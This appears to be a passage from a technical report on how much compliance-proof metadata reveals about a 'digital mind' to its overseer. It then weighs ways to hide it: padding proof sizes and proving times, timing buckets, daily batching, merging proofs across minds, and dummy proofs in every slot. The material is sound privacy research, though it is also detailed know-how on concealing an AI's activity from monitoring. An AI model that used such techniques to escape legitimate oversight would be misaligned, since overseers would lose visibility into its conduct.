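
| Inference | What the overseer would use | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and rest | Arrival times and gaps | Visible in the log itself |
| Kind of task | Rule set, size limit, proving time | Measured for AI systems, mostly with finer data than a log contains |
| Effort and hesitation | Size limit or proving time for a known task | Measured for effort in language models; conjecture for hesitation |
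| Change after an event | Shifts in the number, hours or sizes of proofs | Indirect evidence from telephone records and retrained models; conjecture for a mental change |
| Lasting traits | Months or years of entries | Measured for the human users of AI agents; conjecture for an AI's own traits |
| Content of a thought | All of the above | Measured only with packet-level data; a log could at most help choose between a few prepared guesses |

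#### Activity and rest

If proofs follow soon after each episode, the overseer can see when the mind is busy. If the mind's 100 daily proofs came at random times, a two-hour gap would occur about once every six weeks. If a two-hour gap appeared at the same time every day, the overseer could therefore recognize it as a habit within days.

During the gap, the mind may have been idle or in the middle of one long episode. A size limit of 1,024 on the next proof suggests a long episode. Even if the mind was idle, its inactivity may not resemble human rest, because its operator may have paused it to save electricity.

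#### Kind of task

A visible rule set already reveals the broad kind of task. Once the regime hides the rule set, the 37.1 percent that Pouryousef and colleagues achieved from total volume is probably the best available guide to what the size would still reveal. Tasks with a characteristic length would be easy to identify, but similar tasks would be hard to tell apart. Even with packet-level data, the methods that Li and colleagues tested labelled 35.1 percent of scientific-evidence assessments as general question answering, because both tasks consist of searching, reasoning and writing an answer.

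#### Effort and hesitation

Psychologists have long used reaction times to study how much processing a task needs. The same idea works to some extent for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, a study from MIT's McGovern Institute, compared these models with people in four areas of reasoning. The length of a model's reasoning predicted how long people took, across both individual problems and types of task.

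*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that the relationship held at three different effort settings in two models. It also notes a dispute over whether longer reasoning reflects more computation on the problem or just more words. This matters a lot to an overseer, because a long episode might come from a hard problem or from a mind that tends to be wordy.

Human experience could also mislead the overseer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. People spent less time on the attempts they got wrong, but the five reasoning models spent more. An overseer who assumed that quick answers were the careless ones would therefore misjudge these models.

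Hesitation is harder to infer than effort. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that language models' confidence is related to human response times, which suggests that some signal of uncertainty exists inside the models. But an overseer can't see confidence in a log. Reaction-time experiments also work because the experimenter knows the task. The overseer sees that an episode took 700 units and usually doesn't know what length would have been normal. An overseer who can assign tasks to the mind is in a position much closer to an experimenter's.

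#### Change after an event

A change is easier to detect than to explain. Suppose a mind produces 100 proofs a day, and the number falls to 80 after its owner announces that the mind will be replaced. If the proofs are independent, chance would typically move a four-day total of 400 up or down by about 20, so a total of 320 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Real daily counts vary more because work comes in projects, so the overseer might need several weeks to detect the change.

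The overseer would still not know whether the mind was distressed, because a software update, a faster processor or a new customer could produce the same pattern. Pouryousef and colleagues' comparison of the base model with a related science-trained model suggests that further training can change a model's traffic, but no study has linked a change in metadata to a change in an AI's mental state.

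#### Lasting traits

Researchers have inferred several traits of the people behind AI agents. Zhang, Deng and colleagues guessed which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the record of agents that person had used. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where AI agents are especially useful, the right group was among the first three guesses 73.9 percent of the time. For 49 real people, judged by the agents they preferred, the figure was 69.1 percent. If the groups were equally large, three random guesses would include the right one 25 percent of the time. Accuracy improved as more agents appeared in a person's history.

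*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) inferred up to 19 of 32 traits of simulated users from many sessions with agents that do research on the web. The observer could see which websites the agent visited, and a visit to a clinic's website reveals much more than a proof does. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) studied an observer who saw only encrypted packets, without web addresses. It found that these also leaked personas and that accuracy rose quickly with more labelled examples.

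These results apply most directly to the people a digital mind works for. A log that shows frequent work under the medical rule set might reveal that the mind's owner is ill. None of the studies tried to infer a stable trait of the AI itself, apart from which model it was. We can only guess whether curiosity, caution or anxiety in a digital mind would affect the length and timing of its episodes.

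#### Content of a thought

The 11 size limits and 16 rule sets allow only 176 combinations, or about 7.5 bits per proof. Arrival time adds more bits, but they have little to do with the words. No method could reconstruct 10,000 tokens from so little information. NetEcho used the length of every token or small group of tokens but still recovered only part of the text. An overseer could use a log to help choose between two or three guesses, such as acceptance or rejection of a job applicant, but would have to come up with the guesses first.

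### Whether an outline is enough to do harm

People who consider compliance metadata harmless can point to how much it leaves out. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) set out to find unapproved AI agents on office computers. They built "behavioural twins", programs that behaved like an agent but communicated with a service that had nothing to do with AI. Two detection rules based only on the pattern of processes and connections flagged every twin. In this test, that pattern alone did not show whether an AI was involved, let alone what it was thinking.

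Intentions are especially hard to see. Four of the methods that Li and colleagues tested caught nearly all attacks on websites, which produce distinctive traffic, but missed every case in which an agent wrote malicious code, because it looked like ordinary programming from outside. If observers can't tell harmful code from harmless code using packet-level traffic, a single proof should reveal far less. A mind that spends an hour grieving could leave the same entries as one that spends it planning a garden.

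The opposing view relies on the precedent of telephone records, which many people also considered harmless. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* reports that advocates of mass surveillance have argued that metadata is less invasive because it leaves out what people said. It considers this argument at least partly flawed, since machine learning is good at finding patterns that reveal sensitive content.

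Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell studied telephone records from volunteers to see what such data reveals. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), they conclude that the records "can trivially be reidentified" and support sensitive inferences. MindBlog (2016) lists details the records could reveal, including a relapse of multiple sclerosis, a heart condition, an abortion and plans to buy an automatic rifle. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), Mayer and colleagues call their dataset "small and unrepresentative". They also call their methods "relatively rudimentary" there, which suggests that a better-equipped observer could learn more.

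Telephone records, unlike a log of proofs, include the number called. Someone who calls a heart clinic several times in a week has more or less disclosed the subject of the calls. The nearest equivalent in a compliance log is the rule set, so the comparison with telephone records is strong when each proof identifies a narrow rule set and much weaker when the regime hides it.

In another respect, a digital mind is worse off than a telephone user, because under a permanent regime it produces a proof for every episode, including those in which it only thinks. A telephone company has no record of the weeks a person may spend worrying about a symptom before calling anyone.

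The length of time the records cover also matters. Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could reduce the number of people caught up in a government search of telephone records. A persistent overseer keeps everything. In the example of night-time proofs, even a slight habit could, under favourable conditions, single out a mind within weeks. Nobody knows whether mental traits leave such habits in a log. Until someone finds out, it seems safer to assume that years of detailed entries could support a profile, because the overseer can apply a method discovered in ten years to today's entries.

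The log could also affect what the mind allows itself to think. Microsoft warns that people may hesitate to share information with chatbots without strong privacy protections. A digital mind might go further and cut a difficult deliberation short because a logged size limit of 1,024 at three in the morning could look like a sign of trouble. There is no evidence on whether any digital mind would react this way, and one might not care who reads its log. But if it did care, it could fear a false conclusion as much as a true one, so the harm wouldn't depend on whether the overseer was right. It might change its habits even if nobody ever opened the archive.

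To be reassured, the mind would therefore need to know in advance that a long deliberation leaves the same entry as a short one. Proof that the overseer's current classifiers perform badly would not be enough, because better ones might be developed later.

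## Pad the size and the proving time

A long deliberation leaves the same entry as a short one only if the prover pads, which means adding meaningless work, data or waiting time until the two look alike. Padding can equalise the length of the computation that a proof covers, the time the prover takes, and the size of the proof in bytes. Proving a padding step takes about as much work as proving a real one, whereas waiting takes no work and adding bytes takes almost none.

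### The size in bytes

Groth16, the proof system that Zellic timed in Penumbra, produces proofs of about 200 bytes regardless of the computation's size. The prover combines all the circuit's constraints into one equation with a fixed number of terms, so the proof always consists of three elements of an algebraic group.

A STARK proof grows slowly, roughly with the square of the logarithm of the record's length. After each folding step, the prover answers the verifier's queries with paths through a hash tree. Doubling the record adds another fold and makes the trees one level deeper. In *Tight ZK CPU*, the messages grow in proportion to the number of multiplications.

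If every statement gives the same size limit, the proofs of any true zero-knowledge system have the same size, apart from random variation. Adding filler to a message helps only against someone watching the network, because the recipient has to remove the filler to check the proof.

Zero-knowledge virtual machines can also produce proofs of constant size through recursion, which RISC Zero uses to merge the proofs of separate segments. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) describes the usual design, which merges proofs in a tree until one is left. If the last merge always uses the same circuit, the final proof is the same size for ten segments as for a thousand.

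Even when a proof has a constant size, its proving time still reveals the length of the record, because the prover has to work through all of it. In the running example, 700 units take 20 minutes. At that rate, 1,024 units take about 29 minutes and a single unit takes less than two seconds. The difference is easiest to see in systems like Ceno, from Liu and colleagues, which do only as much proving work as the run requires.

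### The length of the computation

The safest choice is to pad every episode to the maximum of 1,024 units, because the size then reveals nothing. But the mean episode has only 100 units, so the prover does 1,024/100 ≈ 10.2 times the work. The mind's daily proving time rises from 4.8 hours to 49, slightly more than two provers can complete in a day.

Padding to the next power of two adds much less work. If lengths are spread evenly within each doubling, the average episode fills three quarters of its padded size, so the work rises by a third. For the exponential distribution used earlier to estimate entropy, it rises by 44 percent, because more episodes lie just above a power of two than just below the next one. With 11 possible sizes, the padded size reveals at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits per proof. Many STARK provers already round records up to a power of two to speed up arithmetic, so a regime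 that uses one may already be doing part of this extra work.

Nikitin, Barman and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs*, propose a scheme with finer steps, called Padmé. It writes the length L as a binary number, keeps the leading digits and rounds up. The exact rule is to calculate

E = ⌊log₂ L⌋ and S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1

and round L up to a multiple of 2^(E − S). For 700 units, E is 9 and S is 4, so the prover rounds up to a multiple of 32, which is 704. A power of two would have required 1,024.

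Padmé never adds more than 12 percent to a length. The paper gives 11.1 percent as the worst case, for a length of 9, but padding a length of 129 to 144 adds 11.6 percent. In the running example, Padmé adds about 3.5 percent on average and leaves 76 possible sizes, so the padded size reveals at most 6.25 bits.

Nikitin and colleagues tested Padmé on collections of real files. Before padding, an observer could identify 83 percent of 56,000 Ubuntu software packages and 87 percent of 191,000 YouTube videos from size alone. After padding, the figure was 3 percent for each. These results are less reassuring for a digital mind, because a persistent overseer can compare the mix of episode sizes over months without identifying any single episode. With 76 possible sizes, it can see that mix in detail.

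A prover can also divide each episode into equal segments and pad only the last one. Segments of 16 units add about 8 percent to the work, but an overseer who receives the segment proofs separately can count them. Nikitin and colleagues object that no block size suits objects whose sizes differ by orders of magnitude. Padding a 512-byte message to a megabyte makes it 2,000 times larger, while an extra megabyte barely disguises the size of a 700-megabyte film. The waste on short episodes matters less here, because a regime's expense depends on the total work. But long episodes remain easy to tell apart, because one of 700 units has 44 segments and one of 750 has 47.

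| Padding | Work compared with none | Possible sizes | Most that one proof can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Padmé | 1.035 | 76 | 6.25 bits |
| Segments of 16 units | 1.08 | 64 | 6 bits |
| Segments of 64 units | 1.35 | 16 | 4 bits |
| Powers of two | 1.44 | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Always the maximum | 10.2 | 1 | 0 bits |

The work in the table assumes exponentially distributed lengths with a mean of 100 units.

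#### Choosing the sizes for the mind

A designer who knows roughly how long episodes are can do better than any of these general schemes. In *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) looked for the least padding that keeps maximal leakage, their name for min-entropy capacity, below a given limit. They proved that when padding can only increase a size or time, and more padding carries a larger penalty, the best scheme is either a fixed list of permitted sizes or an alternation between two such lists.

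In one test, the sizes of encrypted speech packets could reveal what someone was saying. The software produced packets of 151 different sizes, so each packet's size could leak up to 7.2 bits. The best padding scheme reduced this to 1.81 bits and increased the amount of data sent by 20 percent.

When an exact solution takes too long to compute, Wu and colleagues suggest building the list one size at a time. The designer begins with the maximum and keeps adding whichever size saves the most padding. The best possible lists for the running example show how quickly the price falls:

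| Permitted sizes in units | Work compared with none | Most that one proof can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.2 | 0 bits |
| 220 and 1,024 | 3.1 | 1 bit |
| 74, 186, 392 and 1,024 | 1.7 | 2 bits |
| The best 11 sizes | 1.2 | 3.46 bits |

Allowing a second size saves more than two thirds of the work. Using 11 well-chosen sizes adds about half as much work as using powers of two, for the same ceiling on leakage. But the designer should base the list of sizes on many minds, because a list fitted to one mind would reveal how long that mind's episodes tend to be.

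With two permitted sizes, each proof still reveals up to one bit, and this information can add up over many proofs. Suppose minds with some rare trait exceed 220 units in 13 percent of their episodes, and other minds do so in 11 percent. Each proof then provides 0.0028 bits of evidence on average, and about 4,700 proofs raise the odds of the trait from 1 in 10,000 to even. At 100 proofs a day, that takes 47 days. Only a single permitted size prevents this completely.

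### The proving time

Whether the mind has to do ten times the work depends on who is watching. Someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell whether the prover spent the last half hour computing or waiting. The prover can therefore divide the episode into segments of 16 units, prove only the segments that exist, merge them into one proof with a stated limit of 1,024 units, and hold that proof back until a fixed time. This hides the length from the overseer and a network watcher, and adds about 8 percent more work, plus the work of merging. Whoever operates the machine can still see when the computation stops.

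#### A fixed deadline

The simplest rule is to release every proof a fixed time after proving begins. The longest episode takes 29 minutes to prove, so releasing each proof at 32 minutes leaves a small margin. The proving time then reveals nothing, but the proof's arrival time still shows when the prover started.

Padding the proving time means that an average proof, ready after 2.9 minutes, waits another 29. The deadline also has to allow for queues. If two episodes of maximum length end close together, a single prover needs almost an hour for both, so the regime would need a second prover or a longer deadline.

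#### Bucketing

Bucketing reduces the delay by allowing several release times. Köpf and Dürmuth proposed it in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (2009) to protect cryptographic keys. The designer divides the possible running times into b intervals, called buckets, and the program holds each result until the end of its bucket. With buckets that end after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, proofs in the running example come out after an average of 4.2 minutes.

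One proof can reveal at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits this way, which allows about 94,000 bits over a year's 36,500 proofs. For a secret that never changes, there is a far lower bound. Doychev (2016), in *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*, gives it as

(b − 1) × log₂(n + 1)

bits after n measurements. The proof assumes that the secret stays the same while everything else that affects the time is random and independent from one run to the next. The order of the results then carries no information about the secret, so the attacker learns only how many fell into each bucket. Each count lies between 0 and n, and the last one follows from the others, which leaves at most (n + 1)^(b − 1) possible outcomes. With six buckets and a year of proofs, the bound is 76 bits.

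The random inputs come from blinding, which disguises each message before the program processes it. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves that a secure public-key system stays secure against timing attacks if it uses both blinding and bucketing. *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) shows that blinding alone slows the attacker down but still leaks the whole secret eventually.

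The bound is less useful for a digital mind than for a key. A key has hundreds or thousands of bits, so leaking 76 of them may be harmless, whereas the presence of a trait is at most one bit. The owner of a key can also compensate for a leak by making the key longer, but a mind has nothing comparable to lengthen. When Doychev tested the encryption method ElGamal on a simulated internet server, using two buckets and a slightly longer key took 10 to 28 percent less computation than a version whose running time did not depend on the key. Using more than two buckets never helped.

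Independence is also a strong assumption. Terauchi and Antonopoulos's *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* describes a program with only two buckets that leaks its entire secret. When an attacker sends it a number v, it answers quickly or slowly depending on the v-th bit of the secret, so the attacker only has to try every position. An overseer who assigns work could try the same thing by choosing tasks that take a mind much longer if it has a particular memory.

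Terauchi and Antonopoulos also prove that bucketing does protect a system if its running time doesn't depend on anything the attacker chooses and its ordinary answers are secure. A regime that relies on bucketing should therefore keep the overseer from assigning tasks to the mind. The degree of protection depends on how coarse the buckets are.

#### Predictive mitigation

Bucketing requires the designer to choose the release times in advance. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, describe a method that adjusts the release times while the system runs. A separate program, the mitigator, predicts when each result will be ready and releases it at exactly that time. If a result is late, the mitigator switches to a slower prediction and follows that instead.

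In the running example, the mitigator could start with a deadline of one minute and double it after every miss. The first episode that takes longer than a minute raises the deadline to two minutes or more for all later proofs. The deadline can double at most five times, because 32 minutes is enough for every episode.

The release times depend only on when these doublings happen. Each can happen at any of n proofs or never, so there are at most (n + 1)⁵ possible patterns, and a year of proofs reveals at most

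5 × log₂ 36,501 ≈ 76 bits.

This equals the figure for six buckets but is a much stronger guarantee. It covers everything the proving times could reveal about single episodes as well as stable traits, and it holds even if the episodes aren't independent or an overseer chooses the tasks.

| Release rule | Average time until release | Most that a year of proving times can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.9 minutes | Depends on the precision of the clock |
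| Six buckets | 4.2 minutes | 94,000 bits, of which 76 about a fixed secret if episodes are independent |
| Predictive, doubling from one minute | Rises to 32 minutes | 76 bits |
| Fixed deadline | 32 minutes | 0 bits |

Askarov and colleagues report that mitigators of this kind can keep leakage within any given bound, but reduce performance. For the mind in the example, the advantage over a fixed deadline would not last. An episode that needs more than 16 minutes of proving occurs about once every three days, and the first one permanently raises the deadline to its maximum. Until then, each missed deadline reveals that an episode was unusually long. If the designer knows the maximum length, starting with the fixed deadline is better. Predictive mitigation is more useful when nobody knows how long an episode might take.

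### Random padding wears off

A designer might instead add a random delay to each proof to hide the real proving time. This protects a single proof quite well but fails against an overseer who times many proofs, because the random delays average out.

Suppose the prover adds a random delay of between 0 and 10 minutes, with every length equally likely. The delay's standard deviation is 173 seconds, so a 10-second difference between two kinds of mind is too small to detect in any single proof. But the standard error of an average over n proofs is only 173/√n seconds. After 1,200 proofs, or 12 days, it is 5 seconds, and the difference starts to show. Nikitin and colleagues left random padding out of their comparison partly for this reason.

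Deterministic padding always turns the same length into the same padded length, so the prover doesn't have to store and reuse earlier delays, as it would with random delays. The overseer can still compare how often each padded size occurs over many episodes, unless the prover uses a single size or deadline.

Random padding can nevertheless appear to leak less when leakage is measured by mutual information. Wu and colleagues compare two schemes that use the same amount of padding for a secret with four possible sizes. One spreads each size randomly over the larger ones and has a mutual information of 0.84 bits. The other is a mixture of two fixed lists and has 1.04 bits. The ranking reverses when leakage is measured by the most that an observation can improve a single guess, which is 1.39 bits for the random scheme and 1.17 for the mixture. The same reversal occurred with the two leaks of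 a 64-bit key.

Experts have also misjudged how secure random delays are. In *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009*, Coron and Kizhvatov found that a published method for generating these delays was less secure than its inventors claimed.

### Faults that undo padding

An episode that exceeds the maximum stands out in a log of otherwise identical entries, because its proof arrives late, lists a larger limit or never arrives. If lengths followed the exponential distribution without a cap, about one episode in 28,000 would exceed 1,024 units, or one every nine months. An attacker may also cause one deliberately. Kirschte and colleagues point out that padding a dataset to a fixed size fails if the attacker can submit one twice that size. The mind's software should therefore end any episode that reaches 1,024 units and continue in a new one. A very long deliberation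 then produces two ordinary proofs, and the regime still has to hide that the second closely followed the first.

Compilers can also remove the dummy work used as padding, because they speed up programs by deleting calculations whose results are never used. Turning compiler optimisation off slowed Doychev's constant-time version of ElGamal, which contained dummy operations, by about 10 percent. A prover for padded episodes is safer if its circuit requires the dummy steps, because it can't produce a valid proof without them. Even then, blank steps consist mostly of zeros, which fast provers often process more quickly, so the dummy steps should use data that looks like a real record.

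Either fault makes a padded short episode finish sooner than a long one. The designer should test for both faults by switching off the deadline and timing the compiled prover on episodes of 10 and 1,000 units, both padded to 1,024. The designer should also test the release mechanism separately, on the hardware the regime will use. Cock, Ge and colleagues thought formal analysis could not yet handle timing channels. They collected 2,000 hours of observations to study two such channels and to test defences, including releasing a server's responses at fixed times.

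Power use can reveal the padding even when every proof is sent on time. A processor uses less electricity once it has finished proving and is waiting for the deadline, so the drop marks the real end of the work. The hardware operator can see this drop on a meter, and other software on the machine may be able to detect it too. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Side-Channel Attacks and Protections* (Cheng, Guilley and Rioul, 2023) describes an attack called PLATYPUS, in which a program without special privileges extracted cryptographic keys by reading the power consumption of Intel processors. It also describes Hertzbleed, an attack that uses changes in the processor's clock frequency and can work remotely.

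The designer can check for this by recording power and clock frequency while the prover works on a short episode and then a long one. If the recordings differ and someone untrusted could measure them, the prover has to keep computing until the deadline, and the mind again pays for about ten times the work. Running the prover on a machine that only the mind or its representative can observe avoids most of that expense.

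## Batch proofs and send them on a fixed schedule

Arrival times account for up to 1,115 of the 1,861 bits that the running example can reveal in a day, and padding doesn't hide them. The prover can remove these bits by saving up the day's 100 episodes and sending one proof for all of them at a set hour. An overseer then can't tell from the log whether the mind worked at night, and so can't use night-time proofs as evidence of a trait.

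A daily batch may still reveal the number of episodes. If that number never exceeds 200, it has 201 possible values and reveals at most log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits a day. But a daily count exposes a lasting change, such as the drop from 100 episodes to 80 in the earlier example. A daily tally of episodes under each of the 16 rule sets would reveal up to 61 bits. The statement being proved should therefore be the same every day, for example "there were at most 200 episodes, and each met the approved rule set that applied to it".

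The proof also has to show that the batch leaves nothing out. The prover can check inside the proof that each episode begins in the state where the previous one ended, and publish commitments only to the day's first and last states. Batching also reduces the work that padding adds, because a day's total varies proportionally less than the size of a single episode. If episodes are independent, padding every day to 16,000 units is nearly always enough and multiplies the work by 1.6.

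Batching delays detection. A violation just after one batch closes stays hidden until the next batch arrives. The table shows the options for a mind that has at most 200 episodes a day and whose statements include the episode count. The waits exclude proving time.

| One proof covers | Longest wait before a violation shows | Most that the counts can reveal per day |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | 106 bits |
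| Six hours | 6 hours | 26 bits |
| One day | 1 day | 7.7 bits |
| One week | 7 days | 1.5 bits |

Whether a day is too long depends on the rule. A firewall can immediately block data from going to an unapproved address, so the proof only has to confirm later that the firewall worked. If nothing blocks violations as they happen, the authority will want shorter batches.

### How proofs merge

Proving each episode separately and merging the proofs is usually more practical than putting a whole day's record into one enormous circuit. This is called recursive aggregation, and it works like the outer proof that hides a rule. A merging circuit might take four finished proofs as its secret input, run the overseer's check on each, and produce one proof that all four passed. The prover repeats this until one proof is left.

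The prover can also build a chain, as *zkStruDul* describes. Each step checks the proof of everything so far and adds one more piece of computation. A chain can grow throughout the day, but its steps have to run in order, whereas several machines can work on different branches of a tree at once.

*Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measures how long merging proofs takes. Its system lets people prove that they know the secret from which an Ethereum account is derived, so that they can switch to keys that resist quantum computers. On a laptop, computing one proof takes 98 seconds. Merging four takes another 88 seconds, which adds 22 percent to the time needed to compute them. The merged proof is about 189 kilobytes, the same as a single proof, but takes 82 milliseconds to check instead of 38.

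Each four-way merge reduces the number of proofs by three, so turning 100 proofs into one takes 33 merges. At 88 seconds each, the merges add 48 minutes, or 17 percent, to the mind's 4.8 hours of proving a day. This estimate is rough because Jin and colleagues merged only one level of proofs.

Merging can take a much larger share of the time when proving is fast. ZKsync reports that its zkVM, Airbender, proves an average block of Ethereum transactions in about 17 seconds on one graphics processor. BlockEden's *ZKsync Airbender zkVM* (2026) gives about 35 seconds with recursion included, so merging roughly doubles the time.

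Larger batches spread this work over more items, but the gains level off. *Guppy* (2026) describes a system that lets small devices follow a blockchain. Each proof covers a fixed number of updates and checks one earlier proof. The system handled 159 updates a second with 100 updates per proof and 289 with 800, but only 294 with 1,750, because proving time grows faster than the size of the circuit.

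A technique called folding avoids most of the repeated checking. The prover combines two claims of the same form, along with their secret data, by adding one to a random multiple of the other, then makes a single proof about the final combination. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a survey of systems that prove Ethereum transactions, found that they still relied on full recursive checks and lists merging with less computation as an open problem.

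Some ways of combining proofs don't hide how many were combined. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) combined proofs of up to 30 business activities in an experiment with RISC Zero's zkVM. The composite proof grew with the number of activities, and the time to check it rose from 0.04 seconds for one activity to 0.73 seconds for 30. An overseer could estimate the number of activities from the proof's size or checking time. A designer should therefore produce one combined proof for a batch of one episode and another for a batch of 200, then compare the two on both measures.

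The merged proof's completion time also varies. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), a study of blockchain services that prove blocks in parallel, notes that the result has to wait for the slowest block and then for the recursion. In a compliance regime, a long episode just before midnight would delay the whole day's proof, so a batch needs a fixed deadline, as a single proof does.

### Batching several minds together

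A group of minds can share one proof. If the proof shows that all ten listed members complied, the overseer cannot tell which were active.

Batching gives some protection even if the total is published. Suppose one mind's activity falls from 100 episodes a day to 80, while counts otherwise vary at random. For an overseer who sees that mind's count, the drop reaches three standard deviations in two or three days. With only the total for ten such minds, that takes about 23 days, and the overseer still doesn't know whose activity fell. If the statement gives no total, the drop doesn't show at all.

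#### Who merges, and what the merger sees

If each mind sends finished zero-knowledge proofs, the merger cannot read the records. But it still sees who sent each proof and when, which the batch is supposed to hide. The minds should therefore send their proofs to the merger on a fixed schedule too, and the merger should not work for the overseer.

A mind that merges its own proofs can save some work. Jin and colleagues build each account proof in three layers and add the randomness that hides the secret to only the last layer, since the other two never leave the owner's machine. A mind that has someone else merge its proofs must never send them the unprotected layers.

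Folding exposes more to the merger because it combines the secret data themselves. *ZK-AMS* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that admits people to online platforms anonymously. Each applicant proves that they hold a credential limited to one per person, and anyone may volunteer to merge the applications. The applicants encrypt their data and fold it one after another in encrypted form. They then jointly decrypt only the final combination, which the merger uses to make the proof.

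This protection is slow. Folding took 86 seconds for 16 applicants and 1,616 seconds for 128, and the whole procedure for 128 took half an hour. Each fold depends on the one before, so more machines would help only a little. For a compliance regime, merging finished proofs looks simpler, even if each merge takes more computation than an unencrypted fold.

#### Small and changing groups

A group hides its members only from people who don't already know what the other members did. If the overseer runs nine of the ten minds, it can subtract their episodes from a published total and get the count for the tenth. In ZK-AMS, a merger who colludes with all but one applicant can likewise isolate that applicant's contribution to the decrypted combination. Lin and colleagues therefore promise confidentiality only if at least two applicants don't collude with the merger. A regime would need a larger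 margin, because the overseer may control some minds without the others knowing.

When a mind joins or leaves the group, the overseer can also estimate its average number of episodes per day by comparing the group's average daily total for the 30 days before with that for the 30 days after. If each mind's count varies randomly around 100 a day, the estimate has a typical error of eight episodes. Several members should therefore join or leave together, on dates fixed in advance, and the statement should omit the total. Idle members have to stay in the batch with dummy proofs, or the membership list will show who was active.

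ZK-AMS closes a batch when it is full or when a time limit expires. An early close would reveal that a group of minds was busy, so a regime should close batches only on a fixed schedule.

#### When one member fails

The merging circuit accepts only valid proofs, so a single mind that can't supply one may hold up the whole batch. In ZK-AMS, one applicant who withholds a share of the decryption key stalls the batch. After a time limit, the system excludes that applicant and puts the others in a new batch, but the prototype has no cryptographic way to hold the excluded applicant accountable.

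The merged proof of Jin and colleagues limits the damage differently, by keeping a separate public entry for each account. In a test, when an attacker made one of four entries invalid, the other three still went through. Separate entries reveal little about minds if every member appears every day with the same statement. They do not help if a proof is missing before the merge.

The overseer eventually has to find out which mind failed, and it can do this by asking every member for an individual proof. This fallback lets anyone who can stall the batch force the members to prove compliance individually, and an overseer with a single mind in the group could do so whenever it liked. Each individual proof should therefore cover a whole day and use the same statement and padding as all the others, so that the fallback reveals which mind failed and nothing about when the rest were active.

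### A proof in every slot

If a day is too long to wait for each proof, the prover can use shorter intervals, as long as it sends something in every one. With hourly proofs, for example, the prover sends a dummy proof for any hour in which the mind was idle. A dummy proof is valid but covers no activity. If nobody can tell dummy proofs from real ones, the log contains 24 entries a day that look the same whether the mind was active or idle.

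Each slot needs enough capacity for a busy hour. The mind in the example uses an average of 417 units an hour. If the designer allows for a peak of four times that, every proof covers 1,667 units, even when the mind uses fewer. Proving then takes 48 minutes per slot, or 19 hours a day instead of the 4.8 needed for average use, so one prover can just keep up. If episodes begin at random times, use exceeds the limit in about one hour a month, and the surplus waits for the next slot.

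If no untrusted observer can watch the machine, the prover can again prove only the real segments and wait until the release time to send the proofs. It still needs enough hardware to handle the peak load, so part of the fourfold overhead remains.

Dummy proofs also have to behave like real ones after they leave the prover. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that disguises internet traffic, partly by sending dummy data. The transport protocol QUIC offers special padding, but the recipient does not acknowledge it, so an observer could recognise it by the missing replies. NetShaper instead puts its dummy data into ordinary frames, which the recipient does acknowledge. Similarly, if a proof gets lost, the prover has to resend it even if it was a dummy.

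#### Missed slots

Once all the entries look alike, a missing entry reveals more than any other event in the log. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. If the prover misses one slot in 1,000, a missed slot carries about 10 bits, while an on-time proof carries about 0.0014.

The more often innocent faults occur, the weaker a missed slot is as evidence of a violation. Suppose the mind breaks a rule, and so can't produce a valid proof, in one slot out of 10,000. If the hardware also fails in one slot out of 1,000, only 9 percent of missed slots are due to violations. The mind would miss about nine slots a year because of hardware failures, and if these occur mostly under heavy load, the gaps would also reveal when it was busy.

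A second prover reduces this problem. If the two fail independently, both fail in only one slot out of a million, which is less than once a century. However, 99 percent of the remaining missed slots would be due to violations. This helps an overseer detect violations, but a mind that misses a slot for an innocent reason will find it harder to convince anyone of that. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because both provers could share a power supply or a software bug.

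A grace period helps most if it comes before the proof is due. If a slot closes at 02:00 and its proof is due at 05:00, the operator has three hours to finish proving and restart a crashed prover without the overseer noticing. Accepting proofs up to three hours after the due time would spare the mind a penalty, but the log would still show that the proof was late. The drawback of building in extra time is that the overseer learns of a real violation later.

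An outsider might also cause a missed slot by giving the mind too much to do. NetShaper, by Sabzi and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It allows a fixed time for preparing each transmission, based on the longest time seen in tests, and if preparation takes longer, the theoretical guarantee breaks. A mind's operator can prevent overload by making excess tasks wait before they start, since the regime requires a proof of each episode once it has run.

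### Random disguises

Adding a little random noise to the traffic takes fewer resources than sending something in every slot. McDonald and Bar Or tested this kind of defence against Whisper Leak, their attack for recognising the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation. They scored detection by combining precision with the share of target conversations the attack caught.

Two versions of GPT-4o mini proved hard to protect. Without defenses, the attack scored about 98 percent on them. Padding each message by a random amount lowered the score by 4.5 percentage points, sending tokens in batches of five lowered it by 3.5, and injecting fake packets lowered it by 4.8. Injection typically doubled or tripled the traffic. On most other models tested, batches of at least five tokens removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or could not explain why GPT-4o mini was different.

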